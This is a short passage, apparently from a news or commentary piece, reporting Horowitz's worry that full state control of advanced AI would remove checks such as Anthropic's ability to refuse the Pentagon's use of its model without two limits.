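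Horowitz worries more about the state having "exclusive or monopolistic control" over one of the most powerful technologies ever made. The same officials would decide what to build, who could use it and whether it was safe. He argues that human accountability works only if the people enforcing it respect institutional checks and balances, and he doubts that the present White House does. Anthropic could refuse when the Pentagon wanted to use its model without the two limits. Under full state control, no company could do that, and any limit would depend on Congress, the courts and the officials themselves.
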